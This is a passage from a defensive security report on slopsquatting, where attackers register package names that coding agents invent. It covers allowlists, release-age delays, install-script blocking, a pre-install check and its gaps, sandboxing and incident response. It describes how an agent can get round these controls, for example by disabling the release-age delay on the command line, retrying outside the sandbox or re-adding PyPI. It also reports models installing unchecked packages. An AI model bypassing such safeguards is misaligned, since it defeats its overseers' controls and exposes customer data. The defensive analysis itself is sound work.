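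The main drawback is upkeep. Somebody has to vet each new package and its indirect dependencies, and agents have to wait in the meantime. A list of names alone allows every future version of an approved package, including one from an attacker who has taken over the maintainer's account. Listing approved versions as well prevents this but requires more frequent updates.

A private registry that holds only approved packages can enforce the list. A request for `<invented-name>` then returns a "not found" error, even if the package is on PyPI. This works only if the private registry does not fetch missing packages from the public one and the package manager has no other registry to try. pip's `--extra-index-url` option adds a registry without removing PyPI, so pip would still find the attacker's package there. The `--index-url` option replaces PyPI.

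An agent could undo this by adding PyPI's address to its own install command. The company can prevent that by blocking the agent's access to public registries at the network level.

Companies that keep private JavaScript packages under their own scope should also own that scope on the public registry, as npm's *Config* advises, so that no outsider can publish a package with the same name.

### Default settings in npm, pnpm and uv

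Package managers have recently added protections of their own. The table compares npm 12, pnpm (another package manager for JavaScript) and uv.

| | npm 12 | pnpm | uv |
|---|---|---|---|
| Minimum release age | Off | One day | Off |
| Unit for setting it | Days | Minutes | A duration such as "1 week" |
| Code that runs during installation | Skips unapproved scripts and prints a warning | Stops the install if a script is not approved | May run setup.py if a package is available only as source |
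| How an agent could turn the release age off | A command-line option | An edit to the project's pnpm-workspace.yaml file | A command-line option or environment variable |

These settings protect against an agent's mistakes, but the agent can often change them. In npm, a command-line option overrides every settings file. If an install fails because a package is too new, the agent can rerun the command with the delay turned off, unless the harness blocks that option.

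### Minimum release age

A minimum release age makes the package manager ignore versions that are only a few hours or days old. It is mainly meant to protect users when an attacker publishes a malicious version of a popular package. pnpm's *Mitigating supply chain attacks* explains that npm usually removes such versions within hours, so a one-day delay avoids most of them.

mcollina's *Configuring minimum release age across npm, pnpm, and yarn* warns that the different units can cause mistakes. If a developer copies pnpm's value of 1440 into npm's settings, npm will reject every version less than about four years old. Copying a value of 7 from npm to pnpm gives a delay of seven minutes.

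A delay also holds back security fixes. If the delay blocks a fix that "npm audit fix" would have installed, npm keeps the vulnerable version and prints a warning. Both npm and pnpm let a project exempt particular packages from the delay, so the project can install an urgent fix immediately.

uv's error messages could mislead an agent. When a delay leaves uv with no suitable version, the error does not mention the delay, because uv treats newer files as if they did not exist. An agent may conclude that it has the wrong package name and try another one, which could be an invented name.

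Release-age limits do not protect against a package that an attacker registered long before the install. Churilov's figures imply that the newest of the 25 registered packages in his study was 38 days old by 7 November 2026, and that half were more than three months old, so a minimum age of a month or less would no longer have blocked any of them.

Blocking all 25 would have required a delay of almost six months, which would have held back the company's security fixes for just as long. Even that delay would not have blocked names that attackers registered before Churilov ran his models. A delay still helps in the first days after a malicious package appears, because it gives security companies time to find it and the registry time to remove it.

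### Blocking install scripts

Blocking install scripts stops a JavaScript package from running code during installation. By default, npm 12 skips these scripts but still completes the install, which Socket calls a "soft skip". A company can turn on strict-allow-scripts to make the install fail instead, so that somebody has to decide whether to allow the scripts.

When a developer approves a package's scripts, npm by default records the version as well as the name, so a later version needs a new approval. Approvals take the most work when a project first moves to npm 12. GitHub advises developers to install npm 11.16 or later before upgrading and review its warnings, since any scripts they leave unapproved will stop running in npm 12. A developer with a long list may be tempted to approve everything, which npm allows with a single option.

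npm 12 also blocks dependencies that come from a Git repository or an outside web address, unless the project allows them, as GitHub announced in July 2026. This would have stopped the PhantomRaven packages from fetching their harmful code, which was on the author's own server. pnpm has a similar rule for indirect dependencies. Neither would have stopped PromptMink, whose malicious packages were on npm itself.

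The closest equivalent in Python is pip's option to reject source distributions and accept only wheels. Some genuine packages have no wheel, so this option blocks them too.

None of these controls stops code that runs when the nightly export imports `<invented-name>`.

### Lockfiles, hashes and provenance

A hash in a lockfile shows that a file has not changed since the hash was recorded, but not that the file was safe or the right one to install. If the agent has added `<invented-name>` to the project, the attacker's file will pass the hash check on every build server. The hash does prevent the attacker from later replacing that file with something worse.

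Lockfiles are more useful as the basis for an approval rule. Under such a rule, an agent may install any package already in the lockfile but needs a person's approval to add a new one. This makes new packages easy to spot.

Automated tools can also misread a lockfile. A pnpm lockfile can have two parts, and according to pnpm, a scanner that reads only the first will report that the project has no dependencies and no vulnerabilities.

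Park recommends a signed software bill of materials, which lists the source and version of every component in a build. If somebody later reports that a package is malicious, the company can use the list to quickly find the programs that contain it. The list does not stop anyone from installing a malicious package.

Signed provenance shows where a package came from. If the publisher turns it on, npm publicly links the package to the service that built and published it. This helps expose a version published with a stolen password instead of through the project's usual build process. But an attacker can also build a malicious package from their own public repository and get a valid provenance record. The record would correctly show the attacker's repository, and the reviewer would still have to notice that it was not the intended project.

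pnpm can also refuse a version whose evidence of origin is weaker than that of the package's earlier releases. This rule is no help against slopsquatting, because the attacker has published every release of the package. It can also reject genuine packages when their maintainers change how they publish, so pnpm allows exceptions.

### Human approval

A person who approves each install can ask whether the project needs the package and whether it is the right one. No automatic control does this well. Claude Code normally shows the user each command and waits for approval. Copilot CLI, Codex CLI and Cursor's agent have options that let commands run without approval, and Bagmar and Saraf used those options in their tests.

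A user can approve an install command without vetting the packages it installs. The command `pip install -r requirements.txt` doesn't name any packages, so a user could approve `<invented-name>` without ever seeing it. A better approval request would list only the packages that are new to the project, with each one's publisher, first release date and a link to its documentation.

To keep requests down, a company can allow installs from the lockfile automatically and require approval only for new packages. Someone other than the developer waiting for the agent to finish should approve them, because that developer has a reason to say yes quickly.

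### Security instructions in the prompt

Instructions to the agent are the easiest control to add. Bagmar and Saraf tested three instructions with the three Codex models, five times per model. In one attack, a line in the project's requirements file added an untrusted registry. In the other, the file specified a version of the popular Python package urllib3 with a known security flaw. The table shows how often the models caught each problem before installing.

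| Added instruction | Hidden package source | Vulnerable version |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 0% |
| Be careful about security | 33% | 0% |
| Verify package names and sources, and warn about anything suspicious | 87% | 0% |
| Flag any registry other than PyPI, and don't install undeclared packages that error messages suggest | 93% | 0% |

The instructions worked well for package sources but had no effect on vulnerable versions, which none of them covered. Models seem to check only what they are told to check. When Bagmar and Saraf told Claude Sonnet 4.6 to check versions for known flaws, it caught the vulnerable one in all ten runs, compared with two of ten without the instruction.

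Each percentage in the table comes from 15 runs, so the difference between 87% and 93% is a single run. The most specific instruction also named the trick used in the attack, and a real attacker could choose a different one.

Bagmar and Saraf did not test these instructions on names the model had invented. An instruction to verify names may not help much if the model only looks for the package on PyPI, since the attacker's package is there. An instruction to install only packages the project already declares would be more useful. It would make the agent stop and ask when its new script needs `<invented-name>`, as long as the agent obeyed and did not declare the package itself first.

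Models can often explain what they should have checked, but only after somebody asks. In one session, Claude Opus 4.8 installed tdqm, a misspelling of the popular package tqdm, without checking it. When the user asked about the installation, the model listed the checks it had skipped. The package turned out to be harmless.

### A pre-install check and its limits

Because instructions are unreliable, Bagmar and Saraf also wrote a program for Claude Code that vets packages before they are installed. It is about 400 lines of Python and runs before each command the agent issues. If the command is a pip install, including uv's version, the program applies seven checks. If any check finds a problem, the program blocks the command and tells the agent why, so the agent can warn the user or correct the mistake.

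The table applies each check to `<invented-name>`, assuming that it doesn't resemble a popular name and that the attacker registered it four months ago.

| What the program checks | Result for `<invented-name>` |
|---|---|
| Is the name almost identical to that of a popular package? | Passes |
| Is the package missing from PyPI? | Passes, because the attacker has registered it |
| Did it first appear less than 30 days ago? | Passes |
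| Does the command use an untrusted registry? | Passes, because the package is on PyPI |
| Does a requirements file contain a hidden registry or a vulnerable version? | Passes |
| Does the command change pip's configuration file? | Passes |
| Does the requested version have a known flaw that a later version fixes? | Passes |

The package passes every check, although the program would have blocked it before the attacker registered it and for 30 days afterwards. The program would also block an invented name that is one letter away from a popular package's name. Many of the names that several models invent are that close to a registered package's name, but the registered package may not be popular enough to be on the program's list.

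The program caught the attack in 10 of the 11 scenarios Bagmar and Saraf tested, missing only the error message that recommended data-utils. That scenario is the most like slopsquatting, because the name is registered and only the package's purpose is wrong. The models had all rejected data-utils, so Bagmar and Saraf recommend using the program together with the model's judgement. But when a model invents a name itself, there is no suspicious error message to prompt a rejection.

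The result of 10 out of 11 is also probably too favourable, as Bagmar and Saraf acknowledge, because they designed the program to catch these attacks. Attacks by somebody who knew how the program worked would be harder to catch.

In a test on the 1,000 most downloaded packages on PyPI, the name and source checks raised five false alarms (0.5%). All five were genuine packages with names one letter away from that of another popular package, such as toml and tomli. The rate could be higher in practice, because this test left out the age check, which would flag every new package for its first month.

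The program also has several gaps:

- It reads only pip install commands, so it misses "uv sync" and other commands that install packages without naming them.
- In the published outline, it trusts any registry address that contains a trusted one. An attacker could therefore use an address that begins with "pypi.org" but belongs to a different site.
- It ignores security warnings that have no fixed version, to avoid alarms that nobody can act on. A report that an entire package is malicious would normally have no fixed version, so the program would ignore that too.

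The last two would be easy to fix. For the first, Bagmar and Saraf suggest checking every package the package manager is about to install. The program would need to get that list without building any source distributions.

A company could also block any package not already in the lockfile or on its approved list. Unlike the seven checks, this would stop `<invented-name>` no matter how long ago the attacker registered it.

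### Names that registries block

Registries can protect all their users by refusing to register package names that models often invent. Commands to install those packages would then keep failing harmlessly.

PyPI's list of prohibited names blocks the registration of some invented names. But PyPI's security team found that 41 of the PyPI names Churilov had sent, roughly a third, were still open to registration. He does not report whether PyPI has since blocked them.

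Reporting the npm names was harder because npm's security mailbox no longer accepted reports from outsiders, and the support site directed Churilov to a bug-bounty programme that did not suit academic research. Socket reviewed the 18 names instead. Of the six it considered safe from attackers, four were in Ember's scope, one was an existing package, and one was a holding package.

A holding package, like the placeholder that replaced unused-imports, stops attackers from registering the name, but npm usually creates one only after somebody has used the name for an attack. Installing a holding package also succeeds, so the agent gets no error until its script tries to use the package. Prohibiting a name avoids both problems, because the registry blocks the name in advance and the install fails.

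Blocking names in advance works best for the small group of names that many models invent, because those names come up far more often than the rest. Blocking every invented name would be much harder and would keep genuine packages from using some good names. Registries would also have to update their lists as new models invent different names.

npm is also making it harder to publish packages with stolen credentials. From about January 2027, GitHub plans to stop automated tokens that bypass two-factor authentication from publishing packages directly. A person will have to approve each release made with such a token. This protects genuine packages from thieves, but a slopsquatter owns the account that publishes the malicious package and can approve the release.

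## Limiting what an installed package can reach

In the earlier example, `<invented-name>` passed every check in the pre-install program. After the agent installs the package and its code runs, the company can still protect the customer database by ensuring that the code finds no useful password, can read little customer data, or cannot send anything out.

Most ways of limiting what an installed package can reach come from general security practice. None of the experiments with coding agents tested whether these limits keep a malicious package from reaching a customer database, so nobody has measured how well they work against slopsquatting.

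### Keeping production secrets away from the agent

A sandbox removes some of the user permissions that an agent's commands normally have. The operating system enforces these limits, so they apply to pip and the code it runs, whatever commands the model issues. Sandboxing matters most when nobody approves each command, and many developers work that way, according to OWASP's *Secure Coding with AI Cheat Sheet*.

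The news site DIGIT reports that the UK's National Cyber Security Centre advises companies always to run agents in a sandbox. For the riskiest work, the Centre recommends a disconnected environment with the necessary tools already downloaded. Park recommends installing AI-suggested packages in temporary containers and resetting the containers after each run, but he did not test this. A reset removes anything the package left behind, but any password the package has already sent out remains exposed.

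A sandbox can leave passwords readable. Claude Code's sandbox is off by default, and even when it is on, commands can read most files on the machine, including those that hold credentials. Anthropic provides no list of credentials to block, so the company using Claude Code has to list each file and environment variable itself. If it lists DATABASE_URL as denied, Claude Code removes that variable before running a sandboxed command, so the attacker's setup.py cannot read it.

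Two other defaults weaken the sandbox, though a company can turn both off. If the sandbox cannot start, Claude Code runs commands without it, and if a command fails inside the sandbox, the agent may retry it outside.

Most database drivers, the packages that programs use to connect to databases, cannot connect from inside Claude Code's sandbox, even to a permitted host. Anthropic's workaround is to run the script outside the sandbox. But the export script imports `<invented-name>`, so this would give the malicious code the developer's full access. On Linux, a sandboxed command can reach servers it has started itself, so it would be safer for the agent to start a small test database and run the script in the same sandboxed command.

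A separate container avoids many of these settings, as long as nobody copies production secrets into it. OpenAI's *Agent approvals & security* warns that if its agent runs without a sandbox inside a development container, a malicious project can steal anything in that container, including the agent's login credentials.

### Installing packages before adding credentials

If a task needs a real password, the company can install the packages first and add the password afterwards, so that code that runs during installation can't steal it. Code that runs when the script imports the package could still read the password, so the company should also cut off internet access before adding the password.

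Codex cloud, OpenAI's hosted coding agent, installs a project's listed dependencies in a setup stage that has full internet access and access to secrets. OpenAI then removes the secrets, and the agent works offline by default, so it cannot download a package whose name it invents at this point.

The risk is in the setup stage. If an earlier task added `<invented-name>` to requirements.txt, the setup script may install it while the secrets and the internet are both available. The production database password should therefore not be one of those secrets.

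A credential broker, a separate program that holds a password and adds it to approved outgoing requests, can keep the password out of the agent's environment. OpenAI recommends this arrangement for third-party services. Claude Code can do something similar by showing commands a placeholder and replacing it with the real value as the request leaves. Malicious code can then steal only the placeholder, though it may still make approved requests while running. Claude Code's version suits web services better than databases, since most database drivers do not use the proxy that makes the replacement.

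### Test data instead of customer records

The agent does not need real customer data to write the export script. The company can give it synthetic data, which a program generates, or masked data, which consists of real records with the identifying details replaced. Infosecurity Magazine's *How Security Leaders Can Safeguard Against Vibe Coding Security Risks* recommends keeping agents in development and test environments, with no direct access to production.

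Synthetic data is safer than masked data because it doesn't describe real people. A masked record may still identify someone through a combination of details such as postcode, date of birth and purchase history. But masked data can preserve the irregularities that break scripts, such as phone numbers with extensions or no country code. The company can add such cases to synthetic data by hand.

Test data protects customers only during development. The finished export has to read their real records.

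### Narrow database accounts and short-lived passwords

In production, the rights of the export's database account limit what the malicious code can read from the database. Suppose the customer table also contains addresses and payment details, but the spreadsheet needs only names and phone numbers. In PostgreSQL, a widely used database, an administrator could give the account access to only the necessary columns:

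`GRANT SELECT (name, phone, created_at) ON customers TO nightly_export;`

If the account has no other rights, it cannot read payment details or change any records, but it can still read every customer's phone number. To prevent that, the administrator can instead give the account access to a view, which is a saved query that programs can read like a table. This view would return only the customers added in the past day. If the company has 500,000 customers and adds 300 a day, the code could read at most 300 records in one night instead of 500,000. If nobody detected it for a month, it could still read about 9,000.

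Short-lived passwords limit what an attacker can do later with a stolen one. The US cybersecurity agency CISA (2026) worked with the US National Security Agency and agencies from four other countries on guidance about AI agents, published in May 2026. The guidance recommends short-lived credentials for agents and human approval for high-impact actions, according to the news site CyberScoop.

If the export's password expires after 15 minutes, an attacker cannot log in with it the next morning. But the malicious code runs inside the export, while the password is valid, and may also be able to request a new password the way the script does. Databases generally check a password only at login, so a connection that is already open may stay open after the password expires.

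### Restricting outbound connections

A company can also limit outgoing connections to a list of named hosts, but coding agents have different defaults:

| Product | Default network access for the agent's commands | Main gap |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | No sandbox limits; with the sandbox on, no hosts allowed until someone approves them | The user or company has to turn the sandbox on |
| Codex on the developer's machine | None without approval | Turning network access on allows every host unless the user also turns on a filter |
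| Codex cloud | None | The setup stage has full internet access |
| GitHub Copilot's cloud agent | GitHub's own services and a list that includes package registries | The firewall does not cover setup steps |

An agent usually needs access to at least one registry to install new packages. The list of domains it can reach should be as short as possible, because malicious code can send data to any permitted service that accepts uploads. OpenAI's *Agent internet access* gives a ready-made list for downloading dependencies, which includes github.com, google.com and azure.com as well as PyPI and npm. Anthropic warns that allowing a domain as broad as github.com can let data out. For example, an attacker could include a GitHub access token in the package and have the code upload stolen records to the attacker's own repository.

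Registries can receive data too, because malicious code that can publish a package can put stolen data in it. In September 2025, a self-replicating program called Shai-Hulud compromised more than 500 npm packages, according to CISA's *Widespread Supply Chain Compromise Impacting npm Ecosystem* (2025). It stole developers' credentials and used them to publish infected versions of other packages. If the only host the agent could reach were a private registry that supplied approved packages and accepted no uploads, malicious code could not send data out this way.

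Codex cloud can also restrict the agent to HTTP GET, HEAD and OPTIONS requests, which programs normally use to fetch information. This blocks ordinary uploads, but a program can still send out stolen data by putting it in the address it requests, where anyone with access to the receiving server's logs can read it.

Filters can also miss traffic that goes somewhere other than its stated destination. Claude Code's filter checks the host name a program requests but, by default, doesn't inspect the encrypted contents of the connection. Anthropic says code may be able to use this to reach a host that is not on the allowed list. GitHub warns that sophisticated attacks may bypass Copilot's firewall and says companies should not treat it as a complete solution.

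Even so, a short list would stop simple malware that sends everything to its author's server. Claude Code's sandbox should also stop DNS queries like those in the torchtriton attack, because it blocks the type of traffic they normally use.

### Query logs and decoy passwords

A query log records who connected to the database and what queries they ran. The nightly export runs the same few queries from the same server at the same time, so a login from a laptop or an attempt to read the payment table should stand out. The company has to turn logging on in advance, because PostgreSQL, for example, does not record ordinary queries by default. The company should also keep the log where the export's account cannot change it.

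The log will not show every theft, because if the malicious code copies records that the script has already requested, the database receives no extra query.

A decoy password can reveal a theft that does not appear in the log. The company puts the password in a false connection string and stores the string in an environment variable such as DATABASE_URL_BACKUP. The string points to a server that holds no data and reports every login attempt. No legitimate program uses the string, so an attempt strongly suggests that somebody has stolen it. `<invented-name>` takes all the environment variables, so it would take the decoy too. The company learns of the theft this way only if the attacker tries the password, which may happen weeks later or never.

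If the network filter stops the decoy from leaving, the blocked connection serves as a warning. When Copilot's firewall blocks a request, it adds a note to the pull request with the address and the command that tried to reach it. A reviewer who sees that a phone-number utility tried to contact an unknown server has a good reason to reject the pull request.

### The customer export with and without these limits

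The next table compares the same attack under two configurations. In the first, the developer's shell holds the production connection string, the account can read the whole database, and nothing restricts the network. In the second, the agent works in a temporary container with synthetic data, and the finished export uses an account with limited access and can connect only to a short list of hosts. The results are inferred from how the controls work and have not been tested.

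| Step | Connection string in the shell | Limits in place |
|---|---|---|
| The agent installs and imports the package | The code runs on the developer's laptop | The code runs in the container |
| The code looks for passwords | It finds the production connection string | It finds only a test password, so the attack on the customer database stops here |
| The code connects to the live database | It copies every table | It has no password and no permitted route |
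| The code sends out what it has | The attacker receives the customer database | The network blocks the attacker's server |
| What the company has lost | All customer records, and any other secrets on the laptop | Possibly the project's source code and the test password, if a permitted host accepts uploads |

The attack starts again if a reviewer accepts the new dependency and the company deploys the script. `<invented-name>` then runs in production with all the export's permissions. With the limits in place, it can read the names and phone numbers of one day's new customers, but the attack stops there because the package cannot contact its author's server.

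Some of those records may still get out if the spreadsheet is uploaded to a public storage service, because that host has to be on the list and the attacker may have an account there too. An internal file server would be safer. Neither arrangement stops the code from putting wrong phone numbers in the spreadsheet.

### What to do after finding a malicious package

Suppose somebody reports `<invented-name>` as malicious two weeks after the export goes into production. Running `pip uninstall` removes the package's own files but leaves its dependencies, which may contain the harmful code, and any programs it has downloaded. When attackers compromised axios, a popular JavaScript package, in March 2026, the malicious versions brought in a program that let the attackers control the machine remotely, according to CISA's *Supply Chain Compromise Impacts Axios Node Package Manager* (2026). Uninstalling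 a package also doesn't stop attackers from using a password it has already stolen.

The company should take these steps in order:

1. Isolate the affected machines. This means disconnecting the laptop and build server and stopping the nightly export, while keeping their disks and logs as evidence. If the export keeps running, the malicious code can steal the replacement password the next night.

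2. Revoke every credential the code could have read, working from a clean machine. For temporary build jobs, CISA advises replacing all the secrets given to the affected run, since deleting the container does not make them safe again. The company should also close open database connections, because changing a password usually leaves them running.

3. Search for other copies. For Shai-Hulud, CISA advised companies to check lockfiles, including indirect dependencies, and any internal stores of downloaded packages. Lockfiles do not show packages that an agent installed briefly and removed, so the company also needs the build logs and the agents' own logs. CISA's *Supply Chain Compromises Impact Nx Console and GitHub Repositories* (2026) adds cloud audit records and developers' machines. Each newly discovered machine needs the first two steps as well.

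4. Review the database queries from the date of the first install. Unfamiliar logins, unusually large reads and attempts to use forbidden tables all need an explanation. Normal queries do not prove that the data is safe, so the company should treat every record the export handled in those two weeks as possibly stolen, unless reliable network records show that nothing left. It may then have to tell the customers concerned.

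5. Rebuild the machines from clean copies, after removing the package from requirements.txt, the lockfile and every cache. Hosted agents may keep caches of their own. OpenAI's *Cloud environments* explains that on business plans, everyone with access to a Codex environment shares its cache, so one bad install could reach colleagues' tasks until somebody resets it. The new credentials should go only onto the rebuilt machines.

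CISA's axios alert puts searching for the package before replacing credentials, which makes sense for a company that does not yet know whether it is affected. Once the company finds the package on a machine, it should revoke that machine's credentials before searching further, because an attacker can use a stolen password during the search. CISA also advises companies to keep looking for signs of the malware after the cleanup, in case some of it survived.
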